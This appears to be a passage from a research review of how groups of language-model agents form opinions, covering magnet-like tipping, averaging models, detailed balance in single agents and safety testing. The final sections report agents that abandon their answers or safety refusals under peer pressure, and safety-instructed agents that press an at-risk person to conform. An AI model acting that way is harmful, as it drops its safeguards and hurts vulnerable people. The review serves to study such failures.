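The researchers ran each community four times with the same agents, network and question, and the runs often ended differently. One run might keep its initial majority while another reversed it, so no forecast based only on the setup can be right every time.

Statistical mechanics predicts how often each outcome occurs, so it is fairer to test it on those frequencies. El and colleagues sorted communities by outcome, such as keeping a majority, reversing it or staying split, and compared the share of each outcome in real runs with its share in random simulations of the fitted rule. The shares differed by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, because the simulations began from the real first opinions and many groups keep their initial majority. El and colleagues did not report how close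 a simpler model comes.

### Snap answers and averages

In all three studies, agents must choose between two answers. For mathematics questions, El and colleagues told their agents to give a gut answer without working through the problem, and De Marzo and colleagues asked only for an opinion in square brackets. An agent that is 55% convinced has to answer as if it were certain, and its peers see only the answer. This could make the group look more like a magnet than it would if agents could express doubt.

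Social scientists use a rival model, proposed by Morris DeGroot, in which each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions around them. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents exchanged free text with their neighbours, and the researchers scored the text's sentiment. The agents typically reached consensus. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that DeGroot's model fitted DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly, Qwen2.5 agents well and Mistral Large agents worst. A variant that ties each agent partly to its starting opinion gave similar results.

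Simple averaging and the magnet model both produce agreement, but only the magnet model produces tipping. Under simple averaging, the final opinion changes smoothly with the starting opinions, so a group has no threshold at which it jumps to the other side. An experiment in which the same agents answer both on a scale and in binary form could show how much of the hysteresis comes from the answer format.

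### Detailed balance in a single agent

*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) directly tests detailed balance in single agents that rewrite their own output. The group studies do not report such a test.

In one task, a model received a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 through Z as 26, and had to give another such word. Each answer could then serve as the next prompt. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different words in 20,000 attempts. Under detailed balance, the product of the three transition probabilities around a loop of any three words is the same in both directions. For the 140 loops with enough data, the two products agreed within sampling error.

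They also estimated a potential for each state and checked whether differences in potential matched the logarithm of the ratio of forward to backward transitions. The correlation was 0.92 for an agent that searches for formulas to fit a data set, 0.77 for GPT-5 Nano's words, and between 0.58 and 0.84 for three more word and number tasks. For two control agents whose states were random strings, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.43.

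The researchers fitted the potential to the same transitions they tested, so the comparison needs care. They therefore repeated the analysis on scrambled data, which gave correlations of up to 0.52. The 0.84 comes from only seven pairs of states, so it means little. The result for the formula agent is much better evidence, because it comes from 1,317 pairs and the scrambled data gave a correlation of zero.

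Song and colleagues suggest that language models learn a hidden potential function instead of rules and strategies. A simpler possibility is that the models favour certain words whatever the prompt. A model that ignored the prompt and drew each word g from a fixed distribution q would satisfy detailed balance exactly, since q(f)q(g) = q(g)q(f), and its "potential" would reflect only how often it produces each word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to this, answering "ATTITUDE" to most prompts. Even a partial habit of this kind would raise the correlation without the model representing how far a state is from the goal.

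The result also doesn't cover groups, where an agent's prompt changes whenever its neighbours change. Even for one agent, detailed balance may fail in more complex settings. *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) gives a heuristic argument that it fails for an agent that edits its own plugins, because the model's tendencies and the material it has retrieved bias the edits it proposes.

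### Testing agents one at a time

Developers mostly test a model's safety by questioning it alone. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* argues that such tests don't guarantee that a group of agents will be safe, since an agent can give one answer alone and the opposite when a majority disagrees with it. It also cites work by Ariel Flint and colleagues in which interaction amplified, suppressed or reversed individual agents' biases.

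For groups like those in that study, testers can fix this fairly easily by asking one agent the same question many times while varying the share of peers who appear to disagree. This gives the whole response curve, from which they can calculate whether a group could get stuck on the wrong answer. Testing the agent alone leaves out most of the curve. Testers should use the questions they care about, such as whether an agent will refuse a dangerous request, because an agent's bias between two political opinions may not predict whether it will refuse.

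When agents have different neighbours and write their own arguments, testers also need to run the whole group several times. The share of El and colleagues' communities with a right-leaning majority on political statements rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma 3n and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o mini. The agents' first answers did not reveal this drift. Some drifts were unrelated to content. On mathematics questions, Llama 3.1 communities moved towards one answer label although it was correct only half the time.

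Adding a safety instruction to each agent may not help either. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) tested such instructions in groups working in 16 languages. In Japanese, the agents that received the instruction were the main source of the group's harmful behaviour. Instead of protecting the individual at risk, they talked more about group harmony and pressed others harder to conform than agents without the instruction did.
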